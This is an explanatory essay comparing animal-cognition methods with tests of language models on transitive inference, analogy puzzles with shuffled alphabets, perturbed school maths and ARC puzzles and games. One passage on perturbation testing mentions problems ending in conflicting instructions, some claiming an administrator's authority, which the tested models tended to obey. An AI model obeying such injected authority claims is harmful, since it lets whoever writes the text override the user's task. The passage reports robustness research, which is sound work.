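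The correct explanation may differ between species and even between individuals. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* favours the associative explanation for bees. Drake University's *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that had not been relying on reward values. The same laboratory suggests that some animals arrange the items along a mental line. Allen (2006) doubts that associative accounts built for five items will extend to primate groups, where an animal may have to keep track of scores of others.

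Passing this test doesn't require deduction, because the training doesn't imply that B beats D. The items could be related like rock, paper and scissors. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about neural networks in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They argue that success on untrained pairs reveals a tendency to assume an order.

### A text version for language models

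With a language model, an experimenter can state the relation directly and change one feature at a time. For example, a prompt could describe five invented people who, from tallest to shortest, are Tovik, Brasel, Quemm, Lindro and Fazet. The names are not in alphabetical order, because that would give the answer away. The prompt states the four neighbouring pairs in shuffled order: Quemm is taller than Lindro, Tovik is taller than Brasel, Lindro is taller than Fazet, and Brasel is taller than Quemm. The question is whether Brasel is taller than Lindro. Both appear once as the taller and once as the shorter, so counting how often each is called taller doesn't help. Lindro is mentioned before Brasel, so a model that favours whichever of the two it reads first will answer incorrectly. Half of the prompts should reverse the question, in case the model tends to say yes.

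Next, the experimenter replaces "is taller than" with "is the mother of". Brasel is now Lindro's grandmother, so the right answer is no, but a model that turns every chain into a ranking will answer yes. A model might have learned from its training text that motherhood doesn't carry over along a chain, so a stricter version of the test uses an invented relation. One prompt states that the relation always carries over, another states that it never does, and the prompts are otherwise identical.

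Finally, the experimenter gives fresh copies of the prompt and asks about the four stated pairs. If the model gets these wrong, its failure on Brasel and Lindro may come from losing the premises, which is an auxiliary demand. The table assumes that every solver except the last can look up a stated pair:

| Question | Shortcut: favours the name mentioned first | Shortcut: ranks every chain | Abstract rule | Abstract rule with a memory limit |
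|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated pair | Right | Right | Right | Errors |
| "Taller", pairs in order | Right | Right | Right | Errors |
| "Taller", pairs shuffled | Chance | Right | Right | Errors |
| "Mother", pairs shuffled | Chance | Wrong | Right | Mostly right |

A model that has not retained how Brasel and Lindro are connected may answer "no" for that reason alone, so a correct answer in the last cell means little unless the model has also retained the stated pairs.

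The experimenter should also use many sets of names. *Position*, a paper on testing language models with methods from animal research, cites evidence that pigeons memorised individual pictures when there were 24 of them but used a general matching rule when there were up to 768.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied a related problem, an order with an exception in it. C beats D and D beats E, for example, but E beats C. A solver that gives each item a rank can't store this loop, because ranks are always transitive. In their mathematical model, the response to a pair that the network has been taught is

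response = m × (taught answer) + (1 − m) × (rank of first item − rank of second item)

The taught answer is 1 if the first item wins and −1 if it loses, m is the weight on memory, and a positive response means the network picks the first item. Inside the loop, the ranks are usually reversed. If D ranks 0.2 above C, the response to C against D is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 when m is 0.5, which is correct, and 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 when m is 0.1, which is wrong. The response to pairs the network was never taught depends only on the ranks, so a distorted ranking produces consistent errors instead of random ones. Cheng and Lippl found that language models trained further on such relations generalised by the transitive rule but also made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

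### What language models do

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of transitive inference in GPT-4o. According to the submitted version, GPT-4o answered 97 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt listed animals in their true order of size, 92 per cent when random strings of characters replaced the animals, and 78 per cent when the prompt listed the animals in reverse order of size.

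Rane and colleagues then copied the animal procedure. GPT-4o chose between two words, was told whether it was right, and went on to the next pair, for 60 training trials on a hidden order of seven words. It learned each pair within three to five trials. On new pairs it scored 40 per cent, roughly chance. The researchers concluded that it had no generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

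The feedback task weakly supports that conclusion, because the prompt no longer stated a relation that determined the answer. The fall to 78 per cent is better evidence of a shortcut, because the prompt gave all the necessary information and GPT-4o still did worse when that information conflicted with the animals' real sizes.

Monkeys pass the feedback task, however, and experiments by Geerts and colleagues suggest why GPT-4o might not. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Networks that learned one fixed order in their weights ranked the items and got untrained pairs right. Other networks were given a new order in every prompt and had to answer only about neighbouring items. They learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer, and they did better than chance on new pairs only when the pair included an end item. An animal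 trained over a long period is more like the first group, while GPT-4o had to learn from the prompt because its weights were fixed. Geerts and colleagues also found that six of seven language models did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stored ranking from step-by-step reasoning by how accuracy changes with distance in the order. If each item's rank is uncertain by about one place, a solver that compares ranks will be right 92 per cent of the time for items two places apart and almost always for items six apart. If a solver instead links the premises one at a time, with a 5 per cent chance of error at each step, its accuracy will fall from 90 per cent to 74 per cent over the same distances.

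Forty human volunteers showed both patterns. After learning an order of seven pictures, they were more accurate on pairs that were farther apart in the order. But when they had to work from displayed clues about new pictures, they were less accurate on pairs that were farther apart. Russin and colleagues also tested 22 openly available language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, 15 of the 18 models became more accurate with distance for familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and less accurate with distance for new names in a prompt. In 18 of 19 models, pairs of new names that were farther apart needed more written working.

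These models still relied on prior knowledge when they had to answer immediately. The researchers gave them real-world orders, either correct or reversed, and told them to use only the prompt. Models were more accurate with the correct order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Letting them reason in writing improved their answers to reversed problems in 98 of the 110. A model's wrong immediate answer is therefore poor evidence that it can't make the inference.

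People don't always need deduction for these problems either. Russin and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which volunteers took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an order. These volunteers later did better on new pairs than those who had not taken the drug, although each group had only 11 people.

Russin and colleagues know of no animal other than humans whose accuracy falls with distance. The standard animal test is unlikely to reveal such a drop, because experimenters train the animal on a single order until it can answer from memory. To look for one, they would have to teach an animal to use displayed clues, as the volunteers did, and then show it clues about new pictures. If its accuracy fell with distance, Povinelli and Henley could still say that it was following a chain of visible relations without any concept of transitivity. But a ranking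 built up from past rewards would not explain the result, because the animal would never have been rewarded for choosing those pictures before.

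## Language models on altered versions of familiar problems

An experimenter can change the names in a text version of transitive inference without changing the answer. Researchers have made similar changes to alphabet puzzles, number grids, stories and school maths to test whether language models still succeed when the symbols, wording or irrelevant details change. One long dispute concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet".

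### A shuffled alphabet

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string and other analogy problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Without any training on the problems, GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and it scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to solve a broad range of analogies had emerged from GPT-3's training.

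But the alphabet appears in order many times in a model's training text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar runs of letters to solve the puzzles. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the rules of the puzzles but replaced the ordinary alphabet with an invented one, which they included in the prompt. They made some of these alphabets by moving between 2 and 20 letters, and others by using symbols instead of letters.

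Damian Hodel and Jevin West had made a similar change in 2023, using the alphabet "xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse". The table shows an ordinary puzzle and two based on their alphabet:

| Version | Example | Question | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet, next letter | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Shuffled alphabet, next letter | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c → ? | p d i s |
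| Shuffled alphabet, two letters along | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t |

Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every kind of alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of these puzzles, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, which also involved a change such as a reversed string. With one such change, people solved 36 per cent and GPT-4 27 per cent.

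When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the next letter in the new alphabets, it was always right, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. The models' errors were therefore not simply due to a failure to process the new alphabets.

### Was counting the obstacle?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. In the table's second puzzle, t is the ninth letter and n is the tenth, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the shuffled alphabet. The last letter of the question, c, is the 24th, so the answer ends in s, the 25th. Language models of the time were bad at counting along a list, and the need to count might have hidden their ability to see the analogy.

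GPT-4 on its own solved 21.7 per cent of the shuffled puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, using code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. When the researchers told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its working also helped, but less. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, although all the distances were between −2 and 2.

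Some of the errors were reasonable answers. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Alternative rules of this kind accounted for 38 per cent of the errors GPT-4 made with code, and for 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

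GPT-4's training text might have included Hodel and West's puzzles, because they were online before that text was collected. In a 2024 preprint of their reply, Webb and colleagues checked this by writing new puzzles with a new alphabet. GPT-4 with code did almost as well on these as on Hodel and West's.

Lewis and Mitchell answered the preprint in their own paper, objecting that people don't need to know that c is the 24th letter of the shuffled alphabet to see that s comes after it, and that GPT-4 could already name the next letter. They also point out that GPT-4's code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, which avoids the difficulty the shuffled alphabet was meant to create. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve problems by recasting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 found this method on its own.

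Both sides' measurements can be right because they concern different skills. GPT-4 could give the letter that comes after t, but to solve the puzzle it had to identify how t and n were related, and it was very bad at working out the distance between two letters. This second skill may not be separate from analogy. Counting 24 places along a list probably is separate, but recognizing that one letter follows another is part of finding the rule. An experimenter could test the counting explanation without using numbers by adding statements such as "n comes straight after t" to the prompt. If GPT-4 then solved the puzzles, the obstacle would have been finding the letters in the list.

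Counting doesn't so easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver has to fill a blank. In a simple grid, the rows might be 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank. The original problems always had the blank at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. These are the percentages of correct answers:

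| Solver | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

The models did better than people on the original grids and much worse when the blank moved. GPT-4 could find the blank in all nine positions when asked, so it had not overlooked it. A model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is what its training rewards, but an entry in the middle also has to fit what comes after it. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replicated the digit-grid results with Mixtral, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the high scores on the original grids weren't peculiar to OpenAI's models.

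Lewis and Mitchell found a different shortcut in a set of 18 story analogies. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the wrong story, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides they are probably boring. The matching story followed the original almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it without comparing causes. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the matching stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70. With so few stories, the difference between those falls could be due to chance.

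The order of the answers affected only GPT-4. It was right on all 18 stories when the matching answer came first and on 13 when it came second, while people scored 78 per cent in both orders.

### Children, adults and newer models

Adults who volunteer for online experiments have had decades of practice with puzzles. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, therefore also tested 42 children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in a made-up order of symbols, `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. In this order, if `* @` changes to `* %`, then `~ $` should change to `~ {`. The table gives the percentages of correct answers:

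| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet but much worse with the symbols. A test that used only the Latin alphabet would therefore have given the wrong ranking for transfer. Most of the Greek letters were also new to the children, but they did as well with these as with Latin letters.

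Stevenson and colleagues then tested the models on each rule separately. Even in the made-up order, the models had no trouble with rules about repetition, such as doubling the last symbol, but they struggled to find the previous symbol or the one two places along. They could therefore apply rules about sameness to unfamiliar symbols, but often failed when a rule depended on an order they had only just read. This would also explain why replacing digits with symbols hardly affected performance on the grids, since Lewis and Mitchell had left out the grids that depended on numerical order.

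Not knowing an alphabet's order can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 named neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent. But Stevenson and colleagues limited the models to ten tokens per answer, so the models had to answer without written working, while the children could take their time.

These models are now old, and the strongest newer ones no longer fail on shuffled alphabets. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb's shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five recent models, with 600 puzzles at each interval:

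| Model | Neighbouring letters (per cent correct) | Letters two places apart (per cent correct) | Worst task with letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 | Extending a sequence, 93 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 | Repairing a sequence, 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 | Sorting, 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 | Repairing a sequence, 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 | Repairing a sequence, 7 |

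In Webb's experiment, people had scored 51.5 per cent on the puzzles with letters two places apart. Of the models, only GLM-5.3 scored lower. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 per cent of the neighbouring-letter puzzles even at its low reasoning setting.

GPT-5.4's scores are hard to explain if language models can solve these analogies only in the familiar alphabet. But Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and their puzzles had been online for years. Testing GPT-5.4 on new puzzles in a new alphabet would show whether familiarity with the old ones helped, as similar tests did for GPT-4.

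The very low scores on repairing a sequence, where the solver has to replace one letter that is out of place, may also be misleading. According to Webb's preprint, GPT-4 with code got all 20 of its repair puzzles wrong, but 16 of those answers followed another rule that fitted the example. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct. Qwen may therefore have scored 3 per cent either because it couldn't repair a sequence or because it usually chose a more literal rule, and one could tell which only by examining its wrong answers.

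### Words that help and words that mislead

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) paired meaningless letter strings with words whose meanings could be helpful, irrelevant or misleading. In one puzzle, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. The researchers tested 194 people, mostly students, and seven models. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B did not do significantly worse than people on the basic puzzles.

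The altered versions showed differences that the basic scores had hidden:

- When the researchers added an irrelevant row, such as "pillow" with A P, people and the three best models all lost about 25 percentage points.
- When they changed the order of the rows, the models did much worse and people did not.
- When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug", people lost about 15 points, Claude 3 about 50 and GPT-4 about 60.

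Adding unrelated words is the most informative change, because the solver can ignore them and complete the pattern of symbols. GPT-4 got about 90 per cent right and Claude 3 about 80 per cent when they saw the symbols alone, but they could not find the pattern when unrelated words appeared beside it. Only eight people took this version with the rows in the usual order, and six with the rows in a different order, so it is uncertain how much human accuracy fell.

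When only the last word was out of place, so that "lime" followed "square", "rectangle" and "circle", people scored about 50 points lower than with the symbols alone. Musker and colleagues suggest that people discard the words when none of them are related, but keep trying to use them when most are.

In another set of puzzles, the symbols depended on facts about the words, such as how many legs an animal has. GPT-4 did badly when it had to produce the right number of symbols, and the researchers attribute this to poor counting, as Webb does. But poor counting doesn't explain why the order of the rows or a few unrelated words affected the models so much. Musker and colleagues take those effects as evidence that the models solve analogies differently from people, even when their overall scores are similar.

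By 2026, irrelevant text affected some models less. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested how models reason about two possible causes of the same effect. If a lawn is wet, for example, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. The study replaced familiar content with abstract terms and added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed in any of eight conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent when it answered immediately, but its consistency improved when it wrote out its reasoning first.

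### School maths with new numbers and useless facts

Maths problems have an advantage over analogies because their right answers are rarely disputed. GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems, became a standard test of language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers but keep the steps of the solution. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

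*EffGen* (2026) gives an example of such a problem, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. The answer stays the same if her name changes and becomes 90 if 48 changes to 60, but the solver still has to halve the first number and add the result to it.

New numbers affected the models more than new names did. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce this variation, though Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving any question, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points. The expected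 gap is smaller if the model always solves some questions and never solves others, but a gap of 12 or 15 points is still weak evidence of fragility.

Better evidence is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the altered sets taken together. These models may have seen the originals in training. Their results aren't independent, though, because they all answered the same 100 original questions, which may have been slightly easier than the altered ones. For GPT-4o, the difference in scores was negligible.

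Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In the example from *EffGen*, a competitor sells 30 clips in April. A solver that adds up all the sales will answer 102 instead of 72. The printed example also includes a note in brackets that this information isn't needed, which weakens the test. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and the models continued to struggle when the prompt included worked examples with similar clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

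An added clause also makes a problem longer, and the extra length alone might cause errors. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this with problems padded to a matching length, and with filler that contains no digits. Padding changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points when the models answered directly and 1.6 when they wrote out their working, so length is unlikely to explain large drops.

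Even then, a drop in scores doesn't distinguish models from people. Musker's irrelevant row lowered people's scores by as many points as it lowered the best models', and nobody concludes that people can't reason by analogy. To show that models are unusually distractible, researchers have to give the same altered problems to people.

Later models handle irrelevant facts better, although the improvement is uneven. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small Phi-4-mini. Each kind of change had five levels of severity. Golsefid said a model had collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its score on the unaltered problems, so a model that scored 95 per cent on those would collapse if it scored below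 76 per cent on the altered ones.

The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and odd formatting well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant and excess information, which made GPT-4o mini's performance collapse. But all four models performed very badly when the problem ended with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint to use the wrong operation to a command that claimed an administrator's authority. This failure is weak evidence of poor mathematical ability, because a model might be able to solve the problem and still follow the last instruction it was given.

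All four models also did badly on problems with an impossible premise. An invented example is asking how many boys are in a class of 20 children if 25 of them are girls. The models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. This is a stricter test than changing names, because the problem looks familiar but its structure has changed. The models did reliably notice when essential information was missing, so they weren't calculating regardless of the problem's content.

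Model size and language also affect performance. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant facts to maths problems in Bengali. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length did better overall but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful facts were quantities belonging to a related person or thing, such as the competitor's clips.

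*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models open-ended questions about how events would unfold if something were different. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ranked first and second. All the models fell well short of a perfect score, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Long chains of consequences therefore remain difficult for them. This isn't a transfer test, because the questions have no familiar versions for comparison, and a low score could come from lack of knowledge, missing details or poor reasoning.

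### Right answers and unintended rules

A model can also pass an altered problem by using a rule that the experimenter did not intend. Melanie Mitchell's group checked for this with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each test one basic concept, such as inside and outside. ConceptARC is modelled on ARC, a harder collection that had become a prominent test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5 per cent on one version of ARC. The group gave ConceptARC to o3, a Claude model, a Gemini model and people, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid.

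*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that when the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that didn't fit the examples, or one that fitted them but missed the concept.

This difference can change whether a model or a person appears to be better. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of the grids right and states the intended rule for 70 per cent of those. It then gets both right on 56 per cent of the puzzles. A person who gets 70 per cent of the grids right and states the intended rule for 90 per cent of those gets both right on 63 per cent.

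In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that did not describe the examples correctly but happened to give the right grid. Gemini's rule fitted the examples but relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, and its grid was wrong. People saw colours, not numbers, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the format. That gap would still matter in practice, because a rule based on colour codes should fail if the codes change.

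All of this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. Mitchell found that the stated rule almost always described the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. This makes it unlikely that the models were inventing unrelated explanations. But a model could produce a grid in some other way and write a rule to match it. GPT-4's work on ciphers is a reason for caution, because it often gave the right final word after writing the wrong letters.

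A better check would use the stated rule to predict the model's next answer. The experimenter could choose a new grid on which the stated rule and the intended rule give different results, then present it alongside the original examples in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't follow what it wrote before. If the model's answers keep matching the rule it stated, that rule probably describes how it solves the puzzle, but if they match the intended rule, the model understood the puzzle better than it explained it.

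## First attempts versus learning during the test

Unlike a language model in a fresh conversation, an animal gets only one first attempt at a problem, and after that it may be using what it learned during the test. For example, the crows' totals over 20 trials in the water experiments reflected both what they knew at the start and what they learned along the way. First attempts are therefore the best evidence that an animal had an ability before the test, but a small group provides very few of them.

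### What six first trials can show

With two options, a guessing animal is right half the time. The chance that six animals all guess correctly on their first trial is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. There are six ways for exactly one of them to be wrong, so the chance of five or more correct is 7/64, or 11 per cent. Under the usual 5 per cent threshold, a result from six animals is significant only if all six choose correctly.

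Animals that understood the problem would often fail to meet that standard. Suppose each animal chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, with occasional lapses from fright or distraction. All six will be right in only 0.8⁶ = 26 per cent of experiments, so the group will fail 74 per cent of the time. A group of guessers will fail 98 per cent of the time. Because these figures are so close, a failure is only weak evidence against understanding.

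In a larger group, first-trial results can be hard to explain by luck even if some animals choose wrongly. In Martin-Ordas and Call's cup experiment, 22 of 31 apes chose correctly on the first trial. If all the apes were guessing, at least that many would be correct about 1.5 per cent of the time, which is about as unlikely as six out of six.

Few laboratories have 31 apes, but researchers can also collect more first trials by giving a few animals many different problems, as Logan's team did with crows. However, an animal that keeps meeting new problems may get better at solving new problems in general.

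### Harlow's learning sets

The psychologist Harry Harlow demonstrated this with monkeys in 1949. A monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, one with food under it. The food stayed with the same object when the two changed places, so always choosing the left or right one didn't help. After several trials, Harlow brought out a new pair. He gave the monkeys 344 of these problems, according to Medin (1972). They learned the early ones gradually, but after many problems they could usually choose correctly from the second trial. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set.

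Nothing about the objects showed which one hid the food, so a monkey could only guess on the first trial and learn from the result. A monkey that learned perfectly would be right 50 per cent of the time on first trials and 100 per cent on second trials. If a monkey beat 50 per cent on first trials, Harlow would have suspected an unintended cue, such as the smell of the food or a glance from the experimenter.

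The monkeys could reach this level by staying with an object that had food under it and switching if it had none. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain how they learned to do this if the objects are the only cues. A new object starts with an associative strength of zero, and one reward raises it by the same amount in the first problem as in the 344th. Someone defending an associative explanation can add the monkey's memory of the last trial as a cue. The memory of choosing an object and finding food recurs in every problem, so its link to choosing the same object again can keep growing. This is a reasonable associative explanation, but it implies that the monkey has learned a rule that works on any pair of objects.

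Quick success can come from earlier practice with other problems. Povinelli's chimpanzees had taken part in experiments for 17 years before they mastered the untied rope in a few trials. Part of their speed may have come from a general habit of changing whatever had just failed. To test this, an experimenter could give such animals an equally new problem with an arbitrary solution. If they learned that just as fast, their speed with the rope would be weak evidence that they understood ropes.

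### A language model's earlier experience

Researchers can run many first trials with a language model, because every new conversation is one. But if the model solves the same puzzle in 900 of 1,000 conversations, they know its success rate on that puzzle quite precisely and almost nothing about how it would do on another. To support claims about a general skill, they need to test the model on many different puzzles, just as they need to test many animals to support claims about a species.

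The model also has a far longer training history than Harlow's monkeys. Its training text contains quizzes, worked examples and series of similar puzzles, and training with feedback adds more practice. A model that picks up a new rule from two examples in its prompt may be using something like a learning set. The prompt supplies the information, as Harlow's first trial did, and training has already taught the model how to use it.

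The model's training text may even have included the test itself. Developers can check for this contamination by searching the training text for long passages from the test questions, though this misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders rarely have the training text, so they have to rely on the model's behaviour. They can give it the opening of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or compare its scores on published questions and newly written ones of equal difficulty. They can also check whether its answers contain knowledge that the prompt didn't provide.

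Models receive ARC's coloured-grid puzzles as digits, in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. In its analysis of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC contest, reported that models used the right colours although their prompts didn't explain the code. If a model is given only digits and describes the 3s as green, its training data almost certainly included ARC material. That material may not have included the test puzzles, however, because the published puzzles use the same code.

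### Hidden puzzles

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that François Chollet, who created ARC, wrote 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 for testing. Contest entries run without internet access, so they can't look up answers or send the puzzles out. Commercial models that need more computing power than the contest allows are tested on a separate "semi-private" set, which is less secret because the companies' computers have to process the puzzles.

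Scores on hidden puzzles have risen quickly. The best entry in 2025 solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in the December 2026 results. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that this score came from the hidden part of the test.

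Memorised answers can't explain such results, but familiarity with similar puzzles could still have helped. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. The training included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, but not the answers. The model solved 44 per cent of a public test set from the first version of ARC and 7 per cent of one from the second. Vakde notes that every concept needed to solve the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

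That network was trained from scratch on only the contest material. Its success shows how much of the original ARC a program can solve by learning from a few hundred similar examples. The much lower score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that this kind of learning is less effective on the newer puzzles.

A single submitted answer can also come after many unseen attempts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model each write and test a program to transform the grids, and another process inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This score measures what the system can do after testing and discarding its own mistakes, and the model's first idea may often have been wrong. Similarly, an animal that tried things out where the experimenter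 couldn't see would seem to succeed on its first trial.

### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, makes learning during the test the thing it measures. The model plays an unfamiliar game, move by move, without being told the rules or the goal. It has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. These are the percentage scores of some recent models, with the first row from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal:

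| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not given |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once its reasoning was preserved.

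In the standard setup, the models lose their earlier reasoning. This is an auxiliary demand, a difficulty separate from the ability being tested, so their low scores are poor evidence that they can't learn a game's rules. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the setup that keeps earlier reasoning is fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were just thinking.

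GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is more informative than its score, because trial and error usually takes many actions. If a game could follow any of 64 rules, a player who tries them one at a time needs about 32 attempts on average, while one who chooses actions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities needs six. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

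These games give few signs of progress, so a player that merely repeated rewarded actions would have little feedback to learn from. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra represented how each game worked, but they don't show where it got its method of exploring. Astra may have practiced working out many other games during training, as Harlow's monkeys practiced on earlier problems.

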